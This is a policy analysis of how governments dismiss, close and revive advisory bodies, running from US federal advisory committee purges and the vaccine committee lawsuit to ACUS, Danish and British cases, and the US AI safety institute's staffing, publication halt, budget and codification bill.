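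President Clinton's similar order of 1993 shows that a statute can protect a committee. The total number of committees fell by a third, but the Congressional Research Service reports that the number required by statute fell only from 444 to 422, or about 5%.

### Dismissals under Biden

Biden's officials also dismissed advisers in groups. On March 31, 2021, Michael Regan, the new head of the EPA, removed more than 40 members of the agency's Science Advisory Board and clean-air committee. Regan said the change would help restore scientific integrity and invited the dismissed members to reapply. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had already removed hundreds of people from Pentagon advisory boards while the department reviewed the boards. The outgoing administration had filled some of the Pentagon seats in its last weeks.

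Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas fired members of the Homeland Security Advisory Council and then appointed new ones, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS Secretary renews Homeland Security Advisory Council* (2025).

Regan had a better argument than most officials who dismiss advisers, because a court had struck down a rule that had shaped the committees' membership. But dismissing everyone also removed members whose appointments had not depended on that rule, and it made a later mass dismissal easier to defend. On January 28, 2025, eight days after Trump returned to office, the EPA dismissed every member of the same two committees. The agency has now replaced most or all of its clean-air committee under three successive administrations, so a scientist who joins it should not expect to serve beyond the administration that appointed them.

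Biden's officials mostly refilled the boards they emptied and did not try to reduce the number of committees. The second Trump administration also emptied committees and ended large numbers of them.

### Homeland Security's memo of January 20, 2025

On the day of Trump's second inauguration, Benjamine Huffman, the acting secretary of homeland security, ended all current memberships of the department's advisory committees with immediate effect. In a memo quoted in Defense One's *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against 'misuse of resources'* (2025), he said this was to stop the misuse of resources and make sure the department put national security first.

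The memo covered the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had set up in April 2024 to advise on the use of AI in power grids, transport and other critical infrastructure. Its members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. No statute required the board, and DHS terminated it and seven other discretionary committees on March 7, 2025, less than 11 months after setting it up. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) said only that ending the eight committees was in the department's best interest.

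In the government's database, Bloomberg Law found only three formal terminations at DHS and about a dozen committees without members. The notice may list more because the secretary can exempt some committees from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, and exempt committees need not appear in the database. Counts based on the database therefore probably miss some closures.

Huffman's memo also removed every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigates major hacks. The board, created in 2022, was looking into attacks on nine US telecommunications companies by Salt Typhoon, a group linked to the Chinese government, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) quotes Katie Moussouris, a former member, who said that new members would probably have to start from scratch. The interview notes would survive, but in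 her experience people had to have been in the room to write a report from what they heard. The interruption is hard to reconcile with the memo's promise to put national security first.

The memo also applied to committees required by Congress. WorkBoat's *Trump administration dismisses members of all federal maritime advisory committees* reported that nine panels advising the Coast Guard, on subjects such as towing safety and mariners' training, had lost their members and suspended their work. In a letter posted by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), a senator accepted that every president has a right to choose advisers but objected that DHS had no replacements ready. One of the emptied boards advised on school safety under a 2022 act.

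In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a former member of two DHS committees predicted that their new members would tell the department what Trump wanted to hear. DHS ended both committees in March without appointing new members. It refilled the Homeland Security Advisory Council, with members including Rudy Giuliani, a Trump ally and former mayor of New York, and a chainsaw artist who founded Bikers for Trump. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, lost his seat on the council in January and later regained it.

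### Ending committees across the government

On February 19, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14217, which gave three White House assistants 30 days to list further "unnecessary" committees. Bloomberg Law found that agencies had advised against almost a third of the terminations that followed that year, and its reporting supplied most of the details in the table. Saving Seafood (2025), a fishing-industry news service, reported the cuts at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and The Census Project's *Trump Administration Officially Disbands Census Advisory Committees* (2025) covered those at the Census Bureau.

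| Committee | Date in 2025 | Official reason | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical committee of the Bureau of Labor Statistics | February | It had completed its mission | Its chair said it was still helping to modernize the bureau's surveys |
| Fruit and vegetable industry committee | February 20 | At first that no law required it, then cost | A member said it could meet online |
| NOAA committees on space, climate services and coastal areas | March | They had "served their purpose" | – |
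| Committee on lithium batteries in aircraft | April | – | The Transportation Department had wanted to keep it |
| Three Census Bureau committees | June 10 | Executive Order 14217 | A coalition had written to the commerce secretary in May |
| Five NASA science committees | August | – | The astrophysics chair said the biggest loss was transparency and accountability |

The savings were small. The fruit and vegetable committee had spent $81,000 in its last full year, mostly on flights. Politics explains some of the choices better than savings do. The Heritage Foundation's Project 2025, a plan for Trump's second term, had called one of the census committees a "hotbed for left-wing activists". Politics does not explain the choice of the battery committee, though, and the White House did not tell Bloomberg Law who had chosen the committees or why.

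Brian Feinstein, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, found the policy puzzling because conservative presidents have often filled advisory boards with sympathetic experts to counterbalance career civil servants, and ending the boards gives up that advantage. The White House pointed to a September 29 order renewing nearly two dozen committees established by presidents. Trump has more direct control over those committees, so the renewals suggest that he objected more to advisers he had not chosen than to outside advice itself.

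Some agencies replaced the committees they ended with fewer or less formal ones. In the fall of 2025 the Energy Department dissolved the six committees that had each advised its Office of Science on a field such as nuclear physics or fusion, and created a single committee to cover all six fields. Ad hoc panels took over much of the grant review at the National Institutes of Health, and they do not have to meet in public or have a balanced membership. Christoph Buettner, who chaired one of the old committees and now leads one of the new panels, said the drop in quality outweighed any savings.

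The dismissals continued in April 2026, when the administration removed all 22 members of the National Science Board.

### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and its votes affect which vaccines health insurers must cover. An official who controls the committee therefore has more to gain by keeping it than abolishing it. On June 9, 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., an anti-vaccine activist, removed all 17 of its members.

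HHS (2025) gave two main reasons for the dismissals. Kennedy said the committee had become a "rubber stamp" for industry and that only a clean sweep would restore public trust. HHS also objected that the Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024, and that their terms would have kept the new administration from appointing a majority until 2028. The second reason had little to do with conflicts of interest. Agencies often stagger members' terms so that a committee keeps some experienced people when others leave.

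The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On March 16, 2026, Judge Brian Murphy ruled that Kennedy had broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act's balance requirement by choosing "distinctly unqualified" people. Murphy blocked 13 of the new members from serving and set aside the votes taken since the dismissals, including votes to weaken recommendations for hepatitis B vaccines for newborns and COVID-19 shots. He also blocked a CDC decision to recommend fewer routine childhood vaccines.

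The government appealed only the part about the 13 members. At the October 6 hearing, the chief judge said Murphy's order did not explain what authorized him to block the appointees (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). The committee had not met since Murphy's ruling. It had canceled two meetings, and a third, planned for later that month, was in doubt. The administration argued that the committee lacked the quorum to issue recommendations on flu shots and other vaccines, and that any new appointees would probably need a court's approval.

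The plaintiffs won much more than the scientists who sued the EPA did. They won within about nine months, and the ruling undid decisions as well as a rule. But the 17 dismissed advisers did not return, and the country was left without a working vaccine committee. In both disputes, the courts were better at stopping an agency's new policy than at restoring its old advisers, though two disputes are too few to support a firm conclusion.

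### What a dismissed adviser loses

A committee member who attends three two-day meetings a year at the typical $200 a day earns $1,200, and many members are reimbursed only for travel. An analyst dismissed from a salaried post might lose a hundred times as much, along with health insurance and pension contributions. OTA's staff got at most 60 days' pay, while most dismissed advisers kept their usual jobs.

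The EPA's 2017 rule forced some academics to choose between a committee seat and the research money that pays for their students and laboratories. That money can be worth more to them than a seat, and many left the committees. A ban on outside work would not have put university scientists under the same kind of pressure to leave, because few of them lived on committee pay.

Dismissed advisers lose influence, advance notice of an agency's plans, and sometimes years of unpaid work. One dismissed member of the Cyber Safety Review Board told Axios that the board had needed a few years to settle how it ran its investigations. Former advisers can complain in public with little risk, and several former chairs were named in Bloomberg Law criticizing the cuts. A dismissed civil servant who hopes to work for another federal agency has more reason to keep quiet.

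Members of the AI Safety and Security Board who ran large companies lost almost nothing when DHS dismissed them. An engineer who leaves one of those companies for a salaried job at a government AI body would usually have no job to return to if dismissed.

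## Three other closures: a US legal-reform agency, a Danish technology board and a British royal commission

Most dismissed committee members keep their main jobs, but when a government closes a body with its own staff and budget, its employees lose their jobs and someone has to decide what happens to its files, projects and legal duties. Congress defunded the Administrative Conference of the United States in 1995, then revived it 15 years later under the same law. The Danish Board of Technology lost its state grant in 2011 and became a private foundation. The British government closed the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution in 2011 and did not replace it.

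### Advice on procedure

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) studies how US federal agencies write rules, decide cases and deal with the public. Congress created it in 1964 but gave it no money until 1968, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Administrative Conference of the United States* (2010). By law it has between 75 and 101 members. More than half are federal officials, and the rest are mostly private lawyers and professors. They vote on recommendations, which agencies don't have to follow.

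The US legal-reform agency deals with law rather than science, but it worked much as a science-advice body does. *Statement of Jeffrey S. Lubbers* (2010), by the research director who served until 1995, describes a staff of no more than 20 that recruited academics to do research for small fees. Committees of members then reviewed the reports and drafted recommendations. Agencies, Congress or the courts carried out more than two-thirds of the agency's about 200 recommendations, at least in part. One recommendation ended the "race to the courthouse", in which opponents of an agency decision hurried to file in the court they preferred.

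The comparison is weaker on politics. OTA, which the same Congress defunded, covered subjects such as missile defense, on which a report can embarrass a president. The conference studied questions few voters care about, such as which court hears an appeal against an agency. It therefore had fewer enemies than OTA, but it was also less well known.

In 1995 the House voted to fund only the conference's closure. The Senate voted to give it $1.8 million, but the final bill followed the House and provided $600,000 to close it by February 1, 1996. *An Informal Legislative History of the Reauthorization of the Administrative Conference* (Jensen, 2015) found no definitive reason for the decision. Possible reasons include the agency's obscurity, the new majority's wish to shrink the government, and anger among administrative law judges, who decide cases inside agencies, at a proposal to review their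 performance. Senator Richard Shelby, who chaired the Senate subcommittee responsible for the conference's budget, called it "basically a waste of money" but then sponsored the amendment to save it.

The conference stopped work on October 31. Unlike OTA's staff, nearly all its employees were career civil servants, but they still lost their jobs. A bankruptcy commission took some of the computers, and the American Bar Association, the main professional body for US lawyers, kept the conference's guide to administrative law in print. Lubbers stored old files in his basement for 14 years.

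### Three months for a law, five years for money

Congress never repealed the conference's founding act, and for more than ten years after it closed, members kept introducing bills that gave it new duties. But its funding authorization had expired in 1994, and reviving it required someone in Congress willing to spend time on an agency most members had never heard of.

That person was Chris Cannon, a Utah Republican whose brother had been a member of the conference. Cannon became chair of the House subcommittee on administrative law in 2003. The subcommittee's staff asked Justice Stephen Breyer to testify, and Breyer brought in Justice Antonin Scalia, who had chaired the conference in the 1970s. The two usually disagreed about the law, but in May 2004 both told the subcommittee that the agency had been excellent value. Cannon's bill attracted 18 Republican and 17 Democratic cosponsors, and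 its drafters left out contentious phrases such as "sound science". President George W. Bush signed it that October, a little over three months after Cannon introduced it.

The act authorized about $3 million a year, but appropriators provided nothing for more than four years, although the American Bar Association kept writing to them. Some members thought the White House budget office already did the conference's work, so Cannon's staff had the Congressional Research Service write a memo comparing the two.

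The subcommittee also ran its own study of administrative law to draw attention to the missing agency. One part was meant to examine how agencies choose members of their science advisory committees and guard against conflicts of interest. Several agencies were reluctant to cooperate, even after the subcommittee's leaders from both parties wrote to them, and the researchers never finished that part. Jensen, a lawyer on the House Judiciary Committee who worked on the revival, sees this as evidence that Congress needed the conference, whose members included agency officials. Jensen was not neutral, but agencies would probably have been more open with a body they belonged to.

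Congress renewed the authorization in July 2008. The first new appropriation, $1.5 million, came in a spending law that President Obama signed on March 11, 2009. Cannon had left Congress by then, after losing a primary election in 2008.

The conference could not start spending without a chair, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. By June 2009 Obama had not nominated one, and House appropriators gave this as a reason for refusing a larger budget. Congress later let the conference carry half of its unspent money into the next year. Paul Verkuil, a law professor and former member of the conference, took office as chair in April 2010.

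In *The Administrative Conference at Fifty*, Vladeck credits the revival to the persistence of the agency's supporters. The legislative record fits that explanation. The old statute made their task easier because they could ask Congress to renew and fund an existing agency instead of designing a new one. But the statute alone secured no funding in the nine years between the closure and Cannon's bill.

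### What came back

In May 2010 Verkuil told Congress that he was the agency's only employee. He had help from consultants and from a former senior staff attorney on loan from the General Services Administration. The attorney was probably David Pritzker, who returned early that year and later became deputy general counsel, according to ACUS's *David M. Pritzker*. Lubbers came back as a consultant and then as special counsel, but kept his university post. They are the only former staff whose return is easy to document. An employee who was 45 in 1995 was 60 by the time the agency reopened, so few others were likely to be waiting to return.

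The conference recovered more of its program than of its staff. In December 2010 it held its first full meeting in 15 years and adopted a recommendation on how agencies should consult states before overriding their laws. By September 2015 it had adopted 32 recommendations, a rate close to its old average of about seven a year. It used the same kinds of committees, academic researchers and public votes as before.

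The gap still did some damage. Verkuil (2010), in *Statement of Paul R. Verkuil*, said the closure had stopped the conference from finishing a proposal to change the rules on open meetings. The president had moved some of its work on settling disputes without lawsuits to other agencies, where it seemed to get less attention. Lubbers also pointed to an $8.5 million study of Social Security payments that Congress had commissioned from the National Academies while the conference was closed. He thought the conference could have done nearly as well for 2% of the price. Lubbers was obviously attached to the agency, but even ten times his estimate would have been only a fifth of what the study cost.

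The conference's latest authorization expired in 2011. The House voted 382–23 to renew it, but the Senate did not pass the bill. Congress has kept funding the agency anyway, and the White House's *Other Independent Agencies* (2026) requests $3.43 million for fiscal 2027, enough for 14 full-time posts. Before the closure, Congress had authorized up to $2.4 million a year. Prices have more than doubled since, so the revived agency probably has less to spend in real terms. It adopted four more recommendations in June 2026, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Adopts Four New Recommendations at 84th Plenary Session*.

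### A Danish board without its grant

The Danish Board of Technology (DBT) was set up in 1986 and became a permanent public institution under a 1995 act. It advised parliament on new technology, as OTA had advised Congress, but also asked ordinary citizens for their views. It was best known for consensus conferences, in which a panel of citizens questions experts and writes its own conclusions. *Danish Board of Technology threatened with closure* (2011), by Vetenskap & Allmänhet, a Swedish group that promotes dialogue between researchers and the public, called the board "internationally renowned" and listed climate change and genetically modified food among its subjects.

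Neither this reputation nor the 1995 act protected the board's funding. On November 15, 2011, the government and five other parties, which together held nearly every seat in parliament, agreed on how to divide Denmark's research reserve for 2012 and, as part of the deal, to end the board's grant. In a reply published by Folketinget, the Danish parliament, the science minister, Morten Østergaard, later said that the government had wanted the money for research and was not criticizing the board's work. Money may not have been the only motive, since Østergaard (2012) said in *Skriftlig fremsættelse*, the speech introducing the repeal bill, that the parties also wished to open up the field the board had covered.

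Denmark repealed the board's act, so a later parliament could not revive the board just by funding it, as Congress did with the Administrative Conference. The ministry took over the board's assets and debts. Meanwhile, officials and the board worked out a plan for a private foundation that would earn its income commercially and spend it on public purposes. The foundation came into being on June 20, 2012, about seven months after the budget deal.

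The plan was for the foundation to take on staff and tasks from the board, including some of its international projects. It is unclear how many employees moved. Those who did left a public institution with an annual grant for an employer that had to earn the money to pay them.

The board had anticipated the difficulty and asked the government to set aside money for studies of technology's effects on society. Østergaard refused and ruled out any fixed grant to the foundation, because the closure was meant to free money. A research council could pay for such studies if it chose.

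EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, from a European network of technology-assessment bodies, still lists advising the Danish parliament among the foundation's aims. But a standing grant lets a body study questions it thinks politicians are neglecting, while a body funded by contracts needs a client who wants the answer. The Administrative Conference had a milder form of this problem in the early 1990s, when budget cuts left it dependent on outside money for most of its research. Lubbers believed its funders never had undue influence, but he always worried about how the arrangement looked. The Danish foundation's most likely loss is the studies that nobody commissioned, which is harder to see.

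### The royal commission and the British review

The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution was a standing panel of experts, mostly academics, with a small secretariat. A royal warrant, which is an executive document, created it in 1970. The commission could choose its own subjects, and some of its advice became policy. In 1983 it called for unleaded petrol, and the government agreed at once. In 2000 it proposed cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 60% by 2050, a goal the government adopted three years later. It also criticised the government strongly over its transport policy in 1994.

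As late as June 2008, the royal commission's future looked safe. An independent review had found that it was still needed, and the environment department, Defra, promised to keep supporting it. Defra and the commission had also found possible savings of up to £89,000 a year that did not require closing it (Defra 2008).

A coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats took office in May 2010. On July 22 the new environment secretary, Caroline Spelman, announced that the commission would close. In the statement published by Defra, she argued that few organizations could give environmental advice in 1970 but that many now could, including the research councils and the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. She mentioned the need to cut public spending but did not say how much closing the commission would save. The commission closed in the spring of 2011.

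The closure was part of a review in which departments examined more than 900 public bodies. The UK government said a body could stay outside a department if it did technical work, needed political impartiality, or had to establish facts independently. The government later planned to abolish 199 bodies and merge 120. The National Audit Office (2012), the public spending watchdog, used a different total and found that departments had completed 56 of 262 proposed abolitions by the end of 2011.

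The royal commission seems to have met the third test, and arguably all three. Spelman did not discuss the tests in her statement, which she made almost three months before the government announced the results of the whole review. She argued that other sources of expertise could replace the commission, and she was partly right. Britain had far more environmental expertise in 2010 than in 1970, and the commission deserved some credit for that. But research councils exist to fund research rather than to give advice, and a department that commissions advice usually chooses the question. The transport ministry, for example, would have been very unlikely to pay for the 1994 report.

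Opponents raised this problem with little success. According to Hansard, the official record of debates, one MP asked in the House of Commons how the government would take over the functions of the royal commission and two other bodies. In *Sustainable development?*, a post on a left-wing blog, Shrubsole quoted the Green MP Caroline Lucas calling the cuts an "absolute disaster", but noted that the press had barely mentioned them. The commission had no group like the American Bar Association to campaign for it year after year.

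Around the time it closed the commission, the government created an independent office to check its budget forecasts. Defra also kept its Science Advisory Council, although Spelman (2011), in *Independent Review of the Science Advisory Council to DEFRA*, announced a new model for it. The government was therefore not rejecting independent or scientific advice in general, but the council it kept worked for the department, whereas the commission could choose to investigate the department.

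The commission's members worked part-time, so they lost less than its staff. Its last chair, the ecologist John Lawton, was already leading a separate review of England's wildlife sites for Defra, published two months after Spelman's announcement. The secretariat's staff are harder to trace, but any permanent civil servants among them would have needed new posts while Whitehall was cutting jobs.

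### Law, money and a record of influence

The Administrative Conference adds only one example of an agency revived under an old law. Its revival took an unrepealed statute, a committed sponsor in Congress and a profession that kept asking for its funding to be restored long after most of the staff had found other work.

The Danish board shows that an organization can outlive its public funding by leaving government. Its name and at least some of its work survived, but parliament lost a technology adviser that it paid for and could rely on.

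The royal commission's closure is a warning that past success may not protect an advisory body. Lead-free petrol and climate targets no longer depended on the commission once they were government policy, and Spelman could present the growth of environmental expertise as a reason to close it.

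## The US government's AI safety institute, 2023 to 2026

The US government's AI safety institute has no founding act, unlike the Administrative Conference, which could reopen in 2010 because Congress had never repealed the act that created it. The Commerce Department set up the institute in November 2023, and it has kept testing advanced AI models through a change of president and two changes of name. But in 2026 it lost two directors, stopped publishing its evaluations and came increasingly under White House direction. That June a House committee unanimously approved a bill to establish the institute in law, though the full House had not passed it by late August.

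### From Biden's order to the first renaming

The Commerce Department created the institute at President Biden's direction, as Mitchell recounts in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). It became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Biden's executive order on AI, signed days before the institute's creation, had given NIST tasks such as writing guidelines for testing AI models, and the institute took on much of this work. The department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as the institute's head of AI safety. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the institute test their models, although no law required them to.

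President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The institute stayed open because the Commerce Department had created it under its own authority, not under the order. This also meant the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, could have closed it without asking Congress.

The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February. Its staff were not invited to that month's international AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. A week later, Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the administration was targeting the institute in its mass firing of probationary employees.

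The threat was serious because most of the staff were on probation. The institute was little more than a year old, so it consisted mainly of new hires. Probation covers new hires and some transferred and promoted employees, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025). Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Fortune (2025) that eliminating the institute would not make American AI companies more competitive.

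The institute avoided the mass firing. In March, Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) attributed this to objections from Congress, support from the technology industry and the staff's technical skills. Elon Musk was leading the cuts, and his AI company, xAI, had signed an agreement to work with the institute. It is hard to tell which of these factors mattered most, but OTA never had an industry that wanted to keep it open.

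In June 2025 Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said the center would evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping AI systems secure. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, calls the renaming more than cosmetic. The official emphasis did move from safety toward national security and foreign competitors, but the daily work seems to have changed less. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer, for its July 2026 analysis *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, that it was still testing and studying advanced models as it had under Biden. Christiano was still its head of AI safety.

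### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to direct the center. The White House removed him after four days, reportedly in part because of its hostility toward Anthropic. The Associated Press later wrote that the government had fired Burns, but he may have lost only the director's post, since a correction to Mitchell's story withdrew a statement that he would leave the center.

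Lutnick then turned to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the center: Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported this in October, citing The Information, a technology news site.

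On May 5, during Fall's first weeks, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements for the center to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. The center had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the new administration's priorities. Later that month, the department removed the description of the three new agreements from its website and gave no reason.

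Fall resigned in July after three months. A department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The department made NIST's director, Arvind Raman, acting head of the center and said it expected to name a permanent head within weeks. It had not done so by November 8, when ABC News published an Associated Press investigation of the center. Raman was still running both the center and NIST, which had a budget of more than $1 billion.

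### The June order and the halt to publication

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a new system for assessing advanced AI models. It directed the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Those officials would also decide which models were powerful enough to assess. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Developers would submit models voluntarily.

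A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to stop publishing its model evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the instruction as a pause while the government put the new order into effect. Five months later, according to the Associated Press, the center had still not resumed publishing them.

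Keeping some results secret is defensible, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computer networks could help someone use it to do so. But the pause covered much more than cyberattack methods. In September 2025 and May 2026, the center had published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, comparing them with American models and describing their security flaws. Anyone can download DeepSeek's open models and test them, so secrecy does little to hide their weaknesses from attackers.

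Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, made a similar point in a June 26 letter to Kratsios and Cairncross (Budd 2026). He supported the NSA's new role but said the center's public reports had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the White House to let the center publish as much of its research as possible. Budd made this request within three weeks of the first report, although the Associated Press dates questions from Congress to August.

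The halt resembles the White House's secrecy over Richard Garwin's 1969 report on the supersonic transport, which made it easier for officials to mislead Congress. Nobody has shown that officials have misdescribed the center's findings, but outsiders would have trouble noticing if they did while the evaluations stay unpublished.

### Closer to the White House

The center's name changed a second time in the fall of 2026, after Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as described in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*. By September 30 the new term appeared on NIST's general page about its work in the field, *Super intelligence* (2017). By October 12 the center was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Unlike the first renaming, which announced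 a change of policy, this one seems to have followed from a change of vocabulary, so it is weak evidence about the center's future.

The changes in who supervises the center matter more. In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. According to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026), Clayton's task force had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which would make the report due around the start of February 2027.

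On October 12, Reuters relayed The Information's report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed problems in coordinating with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press reported on November 8 that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to an unnamed White House office. The two stories may describe the same arrangement. Both rely on anonymous sources, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

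Under an informal arrangement, the center officially remains a unit of NIST under the commerce secretary. The arrangement also makes it harder for Congress to find out who decided to withhold a report or change a test.

### Money the center has and money it might get

News reports on the center's budget often put money it can spend beside money that someone has merely proposed. The table keeps them apart.

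| Kind of money | Amount | What it means | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriation, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Money the center may spend | Enacted |
| Technology Modernization Fund loan | $10 million over fiscal 2025 and 2026 | Money the Commerce Department has to repay | Granted before the first renaming |
| President's request, fiscal 2027 | $28 million | A proposal to Congress | Congress was still considering it in June 2026 |
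| Authorization in H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–2032 | Permission for later appropriations | Approved by a House committee |
| Authorization in the draft Great American AI Act | $100 million | Permission for later appropriations | Draft only, as of July 2026 |

The appropriation has not grown as AI models have become more capable. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the center received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) gives the 2026 amount as "up to" $10 million, which does not guarantee the full sum.

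Some sources put the center's fiscal 2026 funding at $15 million because they add the half of its $10 million loan that fell in that year to its $10 million appropriation. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends federal agencies money to improve their technology. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that the loan was for building evaluation tools and helping federal agencies adopt AI safely, a narrower purpose than the center's whole mission. If Congress leaves the appropriation at $10 million for fiscal 2027, the center will have about a third less than the year before, and the department will still owe the loan.

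A second loan would be an uncertain substitute. The fund's authorization lapsed in December 2025, which stopped it from making new investments. Nextgov/FCW's *Funding bill extends TMF and cyber measures through September* (2026) describes a January bill that would extend the authorization only to September 30, 2026.

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows the president's request raising the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million, while IFP gives the request as $27 million. Excluding projects that members of Congress add for particular places, the same request would cut NIST's budget by 28% and its laboratory programs by about 14%. House appropriators proposed slightly less for the laboratories than the president had. The administration clearly values the center, but the center would be growing inside an agency that was losing people and money.

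Estimates of how much money the center needs vary. IFP estimated in May 2026 that a minimal version would cost $26 million a year and that $84 million would pay for all its tasks under the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and the main sponsor of H.R. 9363, put the figure closer to $100 million. Kratsios told him at a July hearing that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", chiefly because companies pay AI experts much more than the government does.

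The center's head count does not seem to be public. Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff and almost six times the funding. IFP's cost model assumes about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including benefits and overhead. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people if the center spent nothing on computing or contractors, though people on loan from other agencies could raise the number.

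### What the codification bill would protect

Congress has tried before to establish the center in law. In September 2024 the House Science Committee approved *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had endorsed. That Congress ended in the winter without passing it.

Obernolte introduced the current bill, H.R. 9363, on June 18, 2026, with three other Republicans and one Democrat. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 a week later. The version it took up, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would protect some parts of the center much better than others.

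Under H.R. 9363, the commerce secretary "shall establish" a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST within 60 days of the bill becoming law. A secretary could then no longer close the center by memo. H.R. 8516 would create the center only "subject to the availability of appropriations", according to Bill Sponsor, a site that reprints legislation, so the duty to have a center would depend on Congress funding it. H.R. 9363 has no such condition, but the history of the Office of Technology Assessment shows that a legal duty does little for an agency with no money.

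H.R. 9363 does not mention the existing center or its employees. The department would presumably turn the present center into the new one, but the bill would not guarantee anyone a job. Even the 1973 plan that abolished the White House science office let the staff move with their work.

The bill would require the center's director to test American and foreign models, set up a process for voluntary testing agreements, and track how American models compare with those of adversaries. The committee added work on AI agents, on making models' reasoning easier to understand, and on AI that does AI research. Because the bill assigns these duties to the director, a secretary could not easily move them to another office. The bill gives the center no power to regulate, and companies could still refuse to take part.

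The bill would require the secretary to appoint a qualified director within three months. The job would have no fixed term, Senate confirmation or protection against dismissal, so the White House could still remove a director after four days. The deadline applies only to the first director, and the bill would not limit how long an acting director could stay after a resignation like Fall's.

Under the bill, the center's director "may" publish evaluations and would decide which ones to release. The bill as first drafted required the center to publish its technical standards and guidelines, according to the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), but the committee's version dropped that duty. Information from companies would stay secret unless they consented to its release. The bill would require an annual report to two congressional committees on the center's budget,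 goals and staffing gaps. Congress would therefore know more than it does now, but a cooperative director could still keep the evaluations private if the president wanted that.

The bill would require White House officials to include the center's director in any discussion among agencies about AI policy. It would also let the director send findings straight to the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Of the bill's provisions, these most directly address the complaint that the center lacks influence.

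The secretary could appoint up to 15 experts outside the normal hiring rules, at salaries as high as the vice president's. Obernolte proposed removing the limit of 15 but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right number.

The bill would authorize $20 million a year, $8 million less than the president requested for 2027. House appropriators could provide more, but the House would have to waive a possible objection. Transformer attributes the $20 million figure to a House rule that caps how much new bills can authorize, and says the rule stopped larger amendments before anyone formally introduced them. But the House Science Committee's record of the meeting shows that Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million and then withdrew it. The chair, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill.

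Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, also withdrew a proposal to authorize $38 million for 2027, including $10 million to repay the existing loan (House Science Committee, *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*, 2026). The remaining $28 million matches the president's request, so the two parties were close to agreement on the center's budget for that year.

The whole section would expire five years after enactment, which could hurt the center more than the low ceiling. If Congress stopped funding the center in 2029 and changed its mind in 2033, it would have no old law to revive, unlike with the Administrative Conference.

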